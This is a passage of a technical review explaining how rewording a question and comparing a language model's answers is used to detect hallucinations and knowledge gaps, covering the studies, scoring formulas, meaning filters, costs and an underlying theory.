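# Detecting What Language Models Do Not Know by Rewording the Question

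## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People use these models to answer factual questions, and the models often give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. Researchers call these wrong answers hallucinations and have proposed many ways to catch them. One of the simplest is to ask the model the same question again in different words. The reasoning is that if the answers disagree, the model does not know the answer. This check doesn't require a reference source or access to the model's internals, so it works even on commercial systems that reveal only the text they return.

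In *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja". When asked who had written the lyrics, ChatGPT named Ravi Shankar Sharma. When asked who the lyricist was, it named Pyarelal Santoshi. The correct answer was Vanshidhar Shukla. A user who saw only one of ChatGPT's answers would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but one who saw both would know that at least one was wrong.

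That much is logic. Getting from "at least one answer is wrong" to "the model does not know" takes a further premise.

### Two conditionals

The premise is that if the model knows, its answers agree. It follows that if the answers disagree, the model does not know, and the check relies on this rule. Zhao and colleagues write that a model "is expected to provide correct and consistent answers" however one phrases the question, and they conclude that it does not know when its answers diverge drastically.

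The converse, that the model knows the answer if its answers agree, does not follow from the premise, and counterexamples are easy to find. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked BERT-large, an early Google language model, who makes Yahoo! Messenger. It answered "Microsoft" under three different wordings, even though the product's name contains the right answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method misses answers that are consistent but wrong.

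Whether the premise is true depends on what "knows" means. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition. It poses four questions about each fact and counts a model as knowing the fact only if most of its graded responses to each question are correct. Under that definition the premise is more or less automatically true, and the rule drawn from it adds no information, because a model that gives different answers to different wordings has failed a test that requires the right answer to all of them.

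Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a loose sense. They call knowledge accessible if at least one equivalent prompt or decoding setting brings out the right answer, with no hints and no retraining. Now the premise is false as soon as one wording works and another fails. BERT-large again supplies a case. Given "Adriaan Pauw was born in" it produced Amsterdam, which is right; with "is native to" it produced Madagascar, and a third wording got Luxembourg. By the loose standard BERT-large has the fact. By the strict one it does not. (It chose from a closed list of candidates, and one hit in three could also be luck.)

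So the claim is circular unless researchers measure knowledge by something other than the agreement between answers. A *knowledge gap* here is a question whose answer the model has not stored in usable form. Nobody can observe this directly, so every study uses a proxy.

### How a model holds a fact and produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Without a search tool, the model can use only the prompt and its parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The parameters contain no readable list of facts.

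Researchers know roughly where language models store facts. The standard design, the transformer, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms each token's representation separately. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the MLP as a memory of keys and values, in which one matrix responds to patterns in the input and a second adds the content associated with them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) supports this for GPT-2. Blocking the early MLP updates at the subject of a sentence removed about 88% of the subject's attributes from its internal representation, while blocking attention removed less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the same pattern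 in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models the early attention layers contributed more.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes factual recall in three steps. Early layers add facts about the subject to its representation, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt, and later attention heads extract the attribute that matches the relation. Rewording a question usually keeps the subject and changes the words that express the relation. A model could therefore plausibly load a fact but fail to output it because of the phrasing.

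Answers can vary with the wording of the question and with the way the software picks tokens. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Under random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable ones. In practice, greedy decoding is only nearly repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the load on a server changes how many requests it processes together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This occasionally changes which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. Still, when greedy answers to two wordings differ, the wording is the most likely cause, which is why Zhao and colleagues use greedy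 decoding for their answers.

### Asking again in the same words

The method most similar to the rewording check repeats the identical question with random sampling and looks at whether the answers match. The literature often calls this self-consistency, but *resampling consistency* is a clearer name because it distinguishes the method from *paraphrase consistency*, the agreement across rewordings. The two can give different results. If a model gives name X 95% of the time under one wording and name Y 95% of the time under another, resampling either question produces mostly matching answers, and only the rewording reveals the conflict.

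Either method has to decide when two answers are the same. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and agree as answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, built *semantic entropy* to deal with this. Their procedure samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, treating two answers as equivalent when each implies the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over groups, a measure of spread:

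SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over the meanings c.

In their worked example, a model gives three answers to "What is the capital of France?" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two count as one meaning with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Entropy calculated without regard to meaning would be 0.94 in both cases.

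Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten sampled answers per question. It separated right from wrong answers better than entropy over raw token sequences did, with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.790 against 0.691. The grouping step can make mistakes. A model asked when BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the procedure put these answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. The rewording check has the same problem.

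A system can act on such scores through *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Sometimes the model itself declines. In other designs, a surrounding program withholds answers with poor scores, and the accuracy of the remaining answers shows how much withholding the others helped.

### How to read the scores

Suppose a check gives four answers agreement scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the answers scoring 0.9 and 0.6 are correct.

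*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*PR-AUC* measures how well the check finds wrong answers. It combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). The check flags the four answers in order, starting with the lowest agreement. The answer at 0.2 is wrong, so precision is 1. The answer at 0.6 is a false alarm. The answer at 0.7 is wrong, so precision is now 2 out of 3. PR-AUC is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each wrong answer, which gives 0.83 here. Guessing would give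 about 0.5, because half of the answers are wrong.

That last detail matters because the guessing level rises with the error rate. On the multiple-choice set ARC-Challenge, Zhao and colleagues report that random scores reached a PR-AUC of 6.29 out of 100 for GPT-4, which made few mistakes, and 64.27 for the much weaker Llama 2. A result of 50 would therefore be excellent for GPT-4 but worse than chance for Llama 2.

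*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If it gives another ten with 60% confidence and six are right, the gap is 0. The ECE across all twenty answers is the average of the two gaps, 0.1. Lower is better, but a confidence score with a low ECE may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

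### Wrong, uncertain, or lacking the knowledge

People often confuse being wrong, being uncertain and lacking knowledge, and the claim about rewording makes it easy to do so. A model is wrong when its answer doesn't match the facts. It is uncertain when its answers to a question vary widely or its stated confidence is low. It lacks the knowledge when training did not store that knowledge in its parameters.

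In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate knowledge from certainty by sorting the wrong answers of three open models along both axes. They found all four combinations. A model that has the right answer may still give a wrong one, either hesitantly or with high certainty. A model that lacks the right answer may also be hesitant or certain, perhaps in the latter case because it memorised something false. To check the knowledge axis, they used steering, an intervention that adjusts a model's internal activations and should help only where the model has the knowledge. Steering reduced wrong answers by up to 22% where they had classified the model as having the knowledge, and by less than 8% where they had classified it as lacking the knowledge.

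If a model's answers agree across rewordings when it is certain and vary when it is not, a rewording check should catch the uncertain model that lacks the answer. It should also wrongly flag the uncertain model that has the answer, and miss both kinds of certain error. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example in which two versions of Llama 3 gave the same wrong answer to a medical question about a pregnant patient. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version changed its choice. The other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark scores the two versions the same, but a consistency check would flag only the first.

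A model that has every relevant fact can still be uncertain and give varied answers if the question is vague. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to missing information from uncertainty in the data itself, and their entropy measures the total of the two.

A model's failure to produce a fact is weak evidence that it has not stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, yet without extra reasoning steps they failed the strict four-question test on 25 to 33%. Part of that shortfall comes from two questions that reverse the fact (asking which band played its first gig at a club, instead of where the band played its first gig). The reversed questions have a different answer, so they are not rewordings in the usual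 sense.

Researchers still use wrong answers as a stand-in for ignorance. Zhao and colleagues label a question "unknown" when the model's answer fails to match the reference, so their experiments test whether disagreement predicts wrong answers. Such a prediction is useful, but the claim is weaker than the one in their title. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between principle and practice when they surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Of these, 23 said the field should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

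Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite, confident errors that no rewording fixes. Plainer terms avoid this confusion. A wrong answer is a *recoverable error* if some equivalent wording of the question corrects it, and a *persistent error* if the model gets the question wrong under every wording tried.

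### From defect to signal

Researchers first studied disagreement between rewordings as a fault to repair. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 relations such as "born in" or "originally aired on", with an average of 8.63 patterns per relation. Experts wrote and checked the patterns by hand. The team then filled in the subjects ("Homeland premiered on ...", "Homeland originally aired on ...") and counted how often a model gave the same answer to two patterns. This pairwise count is harsh. If three of four answers match and the fourth differs, only three of the six pairs agree.

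Consistency ranged from 49.8% for the weakest model to 61.1% for BERT-large, even though the models only had to choose from a list of candidates. It also varied widely by relation. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capitals and 44% on owners.

One comparison in that study bears directly on the two conditionals. Where at least one pattern drew the right answer from BERT-large, 65.2% of pairs agreed. Where no pattern did, 48.1% agreed. Agreement and knowledge do go together, then, but loosely. About a third of the pairs disagreed on facts that BERT-large could produce, and nearly half agreed on facts that it never produced. (The first group probably includes some lucky hits, since scattered answers get more chances to land on the right one, and that would make the true gap somewhat larger.)

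Elazar and colleagues tried to repair the inconsistency with further training that rewarded matching predictions. This raised the consistency of BERT-base, a smaller version, from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly too. But when they left out the ordinary language-modelling part of that training, consistency rose to 80.8% while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. Training can evidently produce agreement without knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat agreement as a sign of knowledge.

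In 2023 several groups began to do this. *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) put multiple-choice questions from ten datasets to three models under many different prompts and used the agreement among each model's answers as a confidence score. This score was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer under a single prompt. Zhao and colleagues went further the same year and built a detector that rewords a question and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model does not know. Elazar and colleagues had found in 2021 that models handled changes in wording badly, including on facts they could get right.

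## Carrying out the check: rewording prompts, meaning checks and scores

In Zhao and colleagues' detector, the model under test performs nearly every step. Given an open question, it writes the rewordings, rejects those that changed the meaning, answers the rest and compares its answers. The procedure needs no second model, but a weak model also writes poor rewordings and compares answers poorly.

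### From one question to groups of answers

The researchers ask the model to reword the question using "different words and expressions" but keeping the same meaning, and not to answer it. They send this prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, because at temperature 0 the model would return nearly the same rewording every time. They later wrote a prompt to get all the rewordings in one call, but their published scores come from the older prompt.

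Next, a filter prompt gives the model the original and one rewording. The model replies "Same" if they describe the same thing and "Contradicted" if they don't. It must choose one of these two replies even when the rewording is only narrower or vaguer than the original. The program drops every rewording that gets a "Contradicted".

The model then answers the original question and the remaining rewordings under greedy decoding. For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a program extracts the final answer and looks for an exact match. For free-form answers, the model receives the question and two answers at a time and judges whether the answers "exactly describe the same thing", such as the same entity or number. The allowed replies are again "Same" and "Contradicted", and the program searches the output for one of those words.

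From these comparisons the program builds groups of matching answers:

1. It picks one answer at random and makes it the first group.
2. It takes another answer and compares it with one randomly drawn member of each existing group in turn.
3. At the first "Same", the answer joins that group. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every answer has a group.

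Drawing one member per group saves comparisons, but it assumes that two answers that each match a third also match each other. This can fail with dates. A model might judge that "1998" means the same as both "October 1998" and "March 1998", although the two months conflict. If "1998" and "October 1998" are already in a group, whether "March 1998" joins them depends on which of the two the program draws. *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reuses the procedure but adds an answer to a group if it matches any member. The result no longer depends on which member is drawn, but March and October can more easily end up together.

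Zhao and colleagues checked both the rewording and the grouping of answers by hand. In a sample of 100 rewordings, 95% of those that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote for open questions kept the meaning, as did 93% of those by the open models Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B. Grouping was less accurate, with a precision on open questions of 89 to 90% for the two OpenAI models and 81 to 83% for the two open ones. If the formula for that precision is right as printed, the score falls when the program splits answers that belong together, which creates false disagreement, but not when it merges answers that conflict, which hides real disagreement. The figures may therefore miss the second kind of error.

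### Scoring the answers

Zhao and colleagues calculate two scores from the answers. The agreement score is the share of rewordings whose answer matches the answer to the original question:

Agreement = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ I(rᵢ, r)

Here n is the number of answers, r is the answer to the original question, the sum runs over the answers rᵢ to the rewordings, and I is 1 for "Same" and 0 for "Contradicted". The entropy score measures how widely all the answers spread over the groups:

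Entropy = −Σ (N(ω) / n) log (N(ω) / n)

N(ω) is the number of answers in group ω. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, no score could be above zero, yet in the accompanying text higher entropy means greater divergence.) This score is semantic entropy, except that it uses counts instead of the model's probabilities, and the answers come from different wordings instead of repeated samples.

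Suppose a user asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and the program adds nine rewordings. Six of the ten answers are 1931, three are 1913 and one is 1937. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten matching answers would give 0 and ten different ones would give log 10, about 2.30.

The agreement score depends on which answer the original question received. If it was 1931, five of the nine other answers match and the score is 5/9. If it was 1913, the score is 2/9. If it was 1937, no other answer matches and the score is 0. The entropy is 0.90 in all three cases.

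Entropy describes the question, while the agreement score describes the particular answer that the user sees. The difference matters most when nine of the ten answers agree and one differs. The entropy is then only 0.33, which looks fairly settled, but if the odd one out is the answer to the original question, the answers to all nine rewordings contradict what the user sees. Entropy also reflects how the answers outside the original's group are split, which the agreement score does not. If the original's answer is in a group of six, the agreement score is 5/9 whether the other four answers all give the same year or four different ones, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

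Other researchers score the same kind of data differently, so one study's numbers are easily mistaken for another's. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, take the most common answer as the model's prediction and its share of the answers as the confidence. In the bridge example, their method would return 1931 with 60% confidence, even if the user's own wording had produced 1937.

Li and colleagues leave the minus sign off the entropy sum, correctly call the result negative entropy, and name it "memory strength". They use seven rewordings, so a question's score runs from 0, when all the answers match, down to −log 7, about −1.95. Calling the score memory strength assumes that scattered answers come from a weak memory, which needs evidence.

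Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, first mark each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and then measure the spread of those marks. If the bridge actually opened in 1925, all ten answers are incorrect and the spread is zero. By that measure the model is perfectly stable, although it has named three different years. Such a score also requires an answer key, so it suits research on models better than a detector in use. (For mathematics problems, they also calculate a version that counts different wrong numbers as different answers.)

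### Adding the oddness of the question

Zhao and colleagues add a measure that has nothing to do with disagreement. They call it atypicality, and it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text of the question:

A(q) = −log P(q) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens xₜ of the question. If a question had three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its total probability would be 0.01 and its atypicality about 4.6. The measure assumes that a model handles phrasing poorly if its training data contained little like it. Long questions get high values simply because they have more tokens, so the researchers also use the average per token, which is about 1.5 here.

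An obscure name makes a question improbable however one phrases it, so atypicality probably reflects rare subjects as well as odd wording. Calculating atypicality also requires the model's token probabilities for the question. The researchers could not get these for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so for those two models the detector uses only agreement and entropy.

To combine these measures into one score, Zhao and colleagues train XGBoost, a standard program that learns a set of decision trees, on questions for which they already know whether the model's answer was right. Producing the measures takes no outside information, but fitting the combination takes a few hundred graded questions per dataset, so the claim that the method relies only on the model itself is only partly true. Scaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up with equal weights did nearly as well, so someone without graded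 questions could still use the method.

### Shuffled options and swapped names

Zhao and colleagues use fixed rules rather than a model to reword multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, because changing a number or qualifier could change the correct answer. They reorder the answer options in commonsense questions and replace people's names in arithmetic problems.

In one of their problems, Tom's restaurant opens two days a week and gets six reservations a night, each for two $5 meals and a $5 bottle of wine. ChatGPT calculated weekly takings of $240, but $108 when the owner's name was changed from Tom to Kanan. The right answer is $180, so both were wrong, and the disagreement correctly indicated an error.

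These rules almost never change the question's meaning. In the hand check, shuffled options kept the meaning every time and swapped names did so 99% of the time (the failures came from confusing the names of animals with those of people). But the rules vary something other than phrasing. Shuffling tests whether the model favours certain positions in a list, and a name swap tests whether an irrelevant detail affects a calculation. A model could pass both tests and still answer differently when someone rewords the question. Results on multiple-choice and arithmetic sets are therefore weak evidence about rewording in the ordinary sense, even where the paper reports them as results of the same method.

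### From synonyms to expansion

Yang and colleagues have the model rewrite multiple-choice questions in four ways, which differ in how far they depart from the original. For each way, they give the model one worked example, about a man warming his hands by rubbing them, followed by the question to reword. They leave the answer options out of the prompt so that the options can't influence the rewording, then put them back. They draw ten rewordings per question.

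One of the test questions is "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?" The options are teeth in the mouth, saliva in the mouth (the correct answer), enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. The examples below are from Llama 2 models, except for the expansion, which is from Mistral-7B.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | Synonyms replace words, and the structure stays | "What section of the digestive system initiates chemical alterations to sustenance?" |
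| Rephrase | The structure changes, and possibly some words | "Which portion of the digestive system initially catalyzes the biochemical transformation of ingested sustenance?" |
| Paraphrase | The model rebuilds the question, often heavily | "In the digestive process, where do crucial transformations initially occur to break down nutrients?" |
| Expansion | The model adds detail or context | A long question about how bodies absorb nutrients, asking which organ starts the transformations "through enzyme secretion" |

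The last two rewordings are flawed. The paraphrase omits the word "chemical", which makes teeth a defensible answer. The expansion mentions enzymes, which appear in two of the wrong options but not in the right one. A Llama 2 expansion of the same question is worse, asking which part has "the most significant logic-based influence on the breakdown of food". If a model abandons saliva as its answer to any of these, that doesn't show it lacks knowledge of where digestion begins.

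Rewording often seems to damage a question's meaning, judging by the drop in accuracy. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B got 74% right in the original wording. When Yang and colleagues took the most common answer across rewordings, accuracy fell to 62% for synonym replacement, 60% for expansion, 56% for rephrasing and 53% for paraphrasing. They suspect that some rewordings completely destroyed the question's meaning, and they describe no step for filtering these out. But changes in meaning can't be the whole explanation, since a model may also do worse on a perfectly good rewording. Rewording made little difference to Llama 2 13B on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, where accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the original 42%.

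### Checking that the meaning survived

A check on the rewordings has to catch two faults, and Faghih and colleagues guard against both. A rewording that changes the question's meaning can make a model's answers disagree even when the model knows the answer. If the rewording barely differs from the original, agreement is little evidence that the model knows the answer.

They generate rewordings with GPT-4.1-mini, adding a short instruction to each request for variety. Some instructions change the structure, for example by reordering clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Others set a tone, such as casual, polite or inquisitive. The candidate rewordings then go through three filters.

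The limit on word overlap removes near copies. The program divides the number of words the two questions share by the length of the shorter one, and keeps a candidate only if the result is below 0.8. "Who wrote Hamlet?" and "Who authored Hamlet?" share two words out of three, so the candidate passes. Changing one word in a forty-word arithmetic problem leaves an overlap of 0.975, so the program rejects the candidate.

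GPT-4.1-mini then judges its own rewordings, with a more demanding prompt than the one Zhao and colleagues use. It has to consider whether the original and reworded questions are interchangeable, carry the same assumptions and allow the same answers, and must reply with a single YES or NO. Because the same model does both steps, it may approve a misreading that it introduced.

The last filter is two-way entailment. A separate, smaller model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, scores the pair in both directions, and each score must be at least 0.75. Testing both ways catches additions and omissions. "A French chemist discovered it" implies "a chemist discovered it", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a rewording that adds "French" fails in one direction.

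Five people judged about 1,250 pairs of questions to test how well this works. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA, whose questions are short and factual. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and 92.4% on the school problems of GSM8K.

Even if 95% of rewordings keep the original meaning, a set of ten contains at least one that doesn't 40% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A rule that flags any disagreement could then raise many false alarms. An entropy score is less affected, since one stray answer among ten only raises it from 0 to 0.33.

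Faghih and colleagues also tested stricter filtering on GSM8K by keeping a rewording only if a second judge, GPT-5, approved it too. Agreement with the human judges rose to about 97.7%, and the average number of rewordings per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the average fell to 4.4. They then measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across wordings. They concluded that the pattern hadn't changed, which is right for weaker models (Llama 3 8B went from 13.7% to 13.1%) but less convincing for the strongest ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. These rates represent a few dozen questions at most out of about a thousand, but the drops are what one would expect. A model that rarely errs has little instability of its own, so bad rewordings can account for a large share of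 the differences the check detects.

None of these filters is designed specifically to catch hints. "Which English playwright wrote Hamlet?" has the same answer as "Who wrote Hamlet?" and is easier. Kim and colleagues screened their machine-written rewordings for hints and then ran a numerical test. For each rewording V of a question Q with correct answer A, they calculated

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q),

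which is positive when the rewording makes the correct answer more probable. The values centred on zero, so the rewordings as a group gave little away. A positive result would have been hard to interpret, because a wording can also raise the probability of the right answer by suiting the model better, without leaking anything.

### How often machine rewordings drift

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a larger human study, examined *semantic drift*, the unintended change of meaning in a rewording. The researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 make five specified kinds of change to short passages about people, taken from a test of social bias. Human annotators judged 4,452 results, and a rewording counted as valid only if it followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning.

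The study gives the share of rewordings that were valid and, among the invalid ones, the share that failed on meaning. The last column shows a rough rate of drift, calculated by multiplying the share of rewordings that were invalid by the share of those that failed on meaning.

| Change | Valid (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Changed the meaning (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| Other prepositions | 82% / 65% | 2% / 2% |
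| Synonyms | 77% / 62% | 9% / 20% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% / 39% | 21% / 11% |
| Formal style | 92% / 89% | 2% / 4% |
| African American English | 72% / 76% | 0% / 1% |

Most invalid rewordings therefore kept the meaning and failed for other reasons, such as extra edits or stilted phrasing. The drift rates could be somewhat too low, because each invalid rewording is counted under only one fault. They still vary widely with the kind of change. With DeepSeek, synonym replacement changed the meaning about one time in five, even though it looks like the most cautious way to reword a question.

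Changing a single word is often enough to alter a passage's meaning. In one passage, two people are interviewing a candidate for a software company, and DeepSeek changed this to a candidate *from* a software company. In another, friends who are "interested" in a room became "fascinated". When GPT-4o tried to change the voice of a sentence about a slow day at a crisis centre, it made the small number of visitors the cause of the slow day.

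People don't fully agree on these judgements either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Between the two main annotators, it was 0.75 or higher for prepositions and formal style, but only about 0.2 for synonyms. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, but some were about meaning, such as whether people who "avoided" a lot of work had "missed" it.

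Chataigner and colleagues also built automatic filters to replace the annotators. These combine grammatical rules, a check for improbable phrasing and a similarity score that compares numerical representations of the original and reworded texts. The filters helped a lot with prepositions, where people had accepted 89% of the rewordings that passed. For synonyms, people had accepted 67%, which is no better than the share of valid rewordings before filtering. One sentence that passed describes "the family for young kids", where the original had a family *with* young kids. Texts that differ by one short word get a high similarity score even when that word changes the meaning.

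These passages are longer than most trivia questions and leave more room for error, which may explain part of the gap between these rates and the 5 to 7% that Zhao and colleagues found in a sample of only 100 rewordings.

A plain request for paraphrases also tends to produce little variety. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for rewordings without specifying a kind of change, their filters classed most of the results as synonym replacement or formal style, though the filters let through many false matches, so the exact proportions are unreliable. The phrase "ingested sustenance" in the digestion question is typical. Users misspell, abbreviate and write casually, and a check built on a plain prompt may never include the wordings they use.

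### What a check costs

With ten rewordings of an open question, the procedure of Zhao and colleagues takes ten calls to write the rewordings, ten to check their meaning and eleven to answer them and the original. Comparing the answers takes at least ten more, for a total of at least 41. If all eleven answers differ, each new answer has to be compared with every existing group, which takes 55 comparisons and brings the total to 86 calls. Using the newer prompt to generate all the rewordings in one call saves nine calls.

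The researchers' figures match this count fairly well. At the prices they paid, the check cost $0.092 per open question with GPT-4, about 38 times as much as the $0.0024 for a method that scores a single answer. Resampling the same question cost $0.046, half as much as rewording, because it skips the writing and checking. For arithmetic problems, where a rule does the rewording and a program compares the numbers, resampling and rewording cost the same.

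Using fewer rewordings saves money. Zhao and colleagues saw only slight gains from increasing the number from 10 to 20 or 30. Yang and colleagues got their best balance of accuracy and calibration with about five. Kim and colleagues use rewordings to sort wrong answers into recoverable and persistent ones. They started with 30 per question and found that about 10 gave nearly the same labels (a kappa of about 0.8).

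Rewordings can also be reused. PopQA, one of the two question sets Li and colleagues used, fills fixed templates with different names, so they reworded each template once and applied the result to every question built on it. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to check the rewordings and compare the answers, and regenerated any rewording that failed until it passed. This shifts much of the work to a cheaper model, but it makes the check depend on which questions an 8-billion-parameter model classifies as the same.

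## Theory: what disagreement between rewordings can measure

A check that takes 40 or more calls per question is worth running only if its score measures something about the model. In the most explicit theory of what it might measure, Yang and colleagues argue that agreement across rewordings can recover the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Commercial services often hide this probability. Even if the theory is right, the probability may not reflect what the model knows.

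### Noise and margin

The theory covers a multiple-choice question with two serious candidates, A and B, under greedy decoding. By its last layer, the network has turned the question into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. It calculates a score for each answer from that representation and outputs the answer with the higher score. The difference between the two scores is the margin, m, and the model's probability for A depends on nothing else:

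p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Greedy decoding hides the difference, because it returns A whenever the margin is above zero.

Rewording the question changes the representation slightly. Yang and colleagues treat this change as random noise around the average representation of all the rewordings. The noise raises or lowers the margin, and the answer flips to B when it pushes the margin below zero. They assume that the noise in the margin follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. If that distribution has scale s, the share of rewordings that give A is

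P(m + noise > 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/s)).

At s = 1 this is the formula for p(A), so counting the answers recovers the hidden probability. This works mostly because the noise's cumulative distribution is the same logistic curve that the last layer uses to turn margins into probabilities.

At any other scale, the share of answers and the probability come apart:

| Margin | Model's probability for A | Share giving A, s = 0.5 | Share giving A, s = 1 | Share giving A, s = 2 |
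|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A share of 0.88 could come from a narrow margin and rewordings that add little noise, or from a wide margin and rewordings that add a lot. We can estimate only the ratio m/s from the count, so the score depends on the rewordings as well as on the model. If s were the same for every question, this would not affect AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. But if s varies between questions, it distorts the ranking. A question with a margin of 4 and noise of scale 4 gets 0.73, which ranks it below a question with a margin of 1 and noise of scale 0.5, which gets 0.88.

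Yang and colleagues tested the logistic assumption only with Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge questions reworded by expansion. They drew 100 samples of the noise, compared their cumulative distribution with the logistic curve at s = 1, and found the two "often close", which is encouraging but narrow evidence. Their proof covers only questions with two possible answers. They expect it to hold approximately when two options are far more probable than the rest, a condition that may suit a four-option quiz better than an open question with thousands of possible names.

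Another weak spot in the theory is the average representation. The noise averages zero by construction, but the average rewording need not be close to the user's question. In the theory, the average representation produces the most common answer. On the tested combination, the most common answer was right much less often than the answer to the original question, so for many questions the average must have been on the other side of the boundary from the original.

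### Whether random sampling would do as well

Yang and colleagues extend the theory to random sampling, which they treat as a further source of noise. The two scales combine as √(s²sampling + s²rewording), and extra noise of either kind pulls the share of A towards one half. They draw an awkward conclusion from this. If someone sampled answers to the original question and rescaled the resulting confidence by a suitable constant, they expect that this "should be able to match the best performance of rephrasings". (In their own measurements, greedy decoding with rewording often gave the best trade-off between accuracy and calibration.)

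That concession may go too far. In the earlier example, the model names X under one wording and Y under another, each 95% of the time. The margins are about +2.9 and −2.9, so their average is near zero. Rescaling samples from the first wording cannot reveal the margin under the second. The concession holds only if the original question's margin is close to the average across its rewordings, and the drop in accuracy is a reason to doubt that it is.

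### Where the noise comes from

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, arrive at a similar picture without assuming any distribution. They treat the language model as a smooth function of its internal representation h. When a rewording moves h by Δh, the log-probability of an answer changes by roughly the gradient (how steeply the log-probability rises or falls around h) times the movement. That sets a limit on the change:

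|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient‖ · ‖Δh‖

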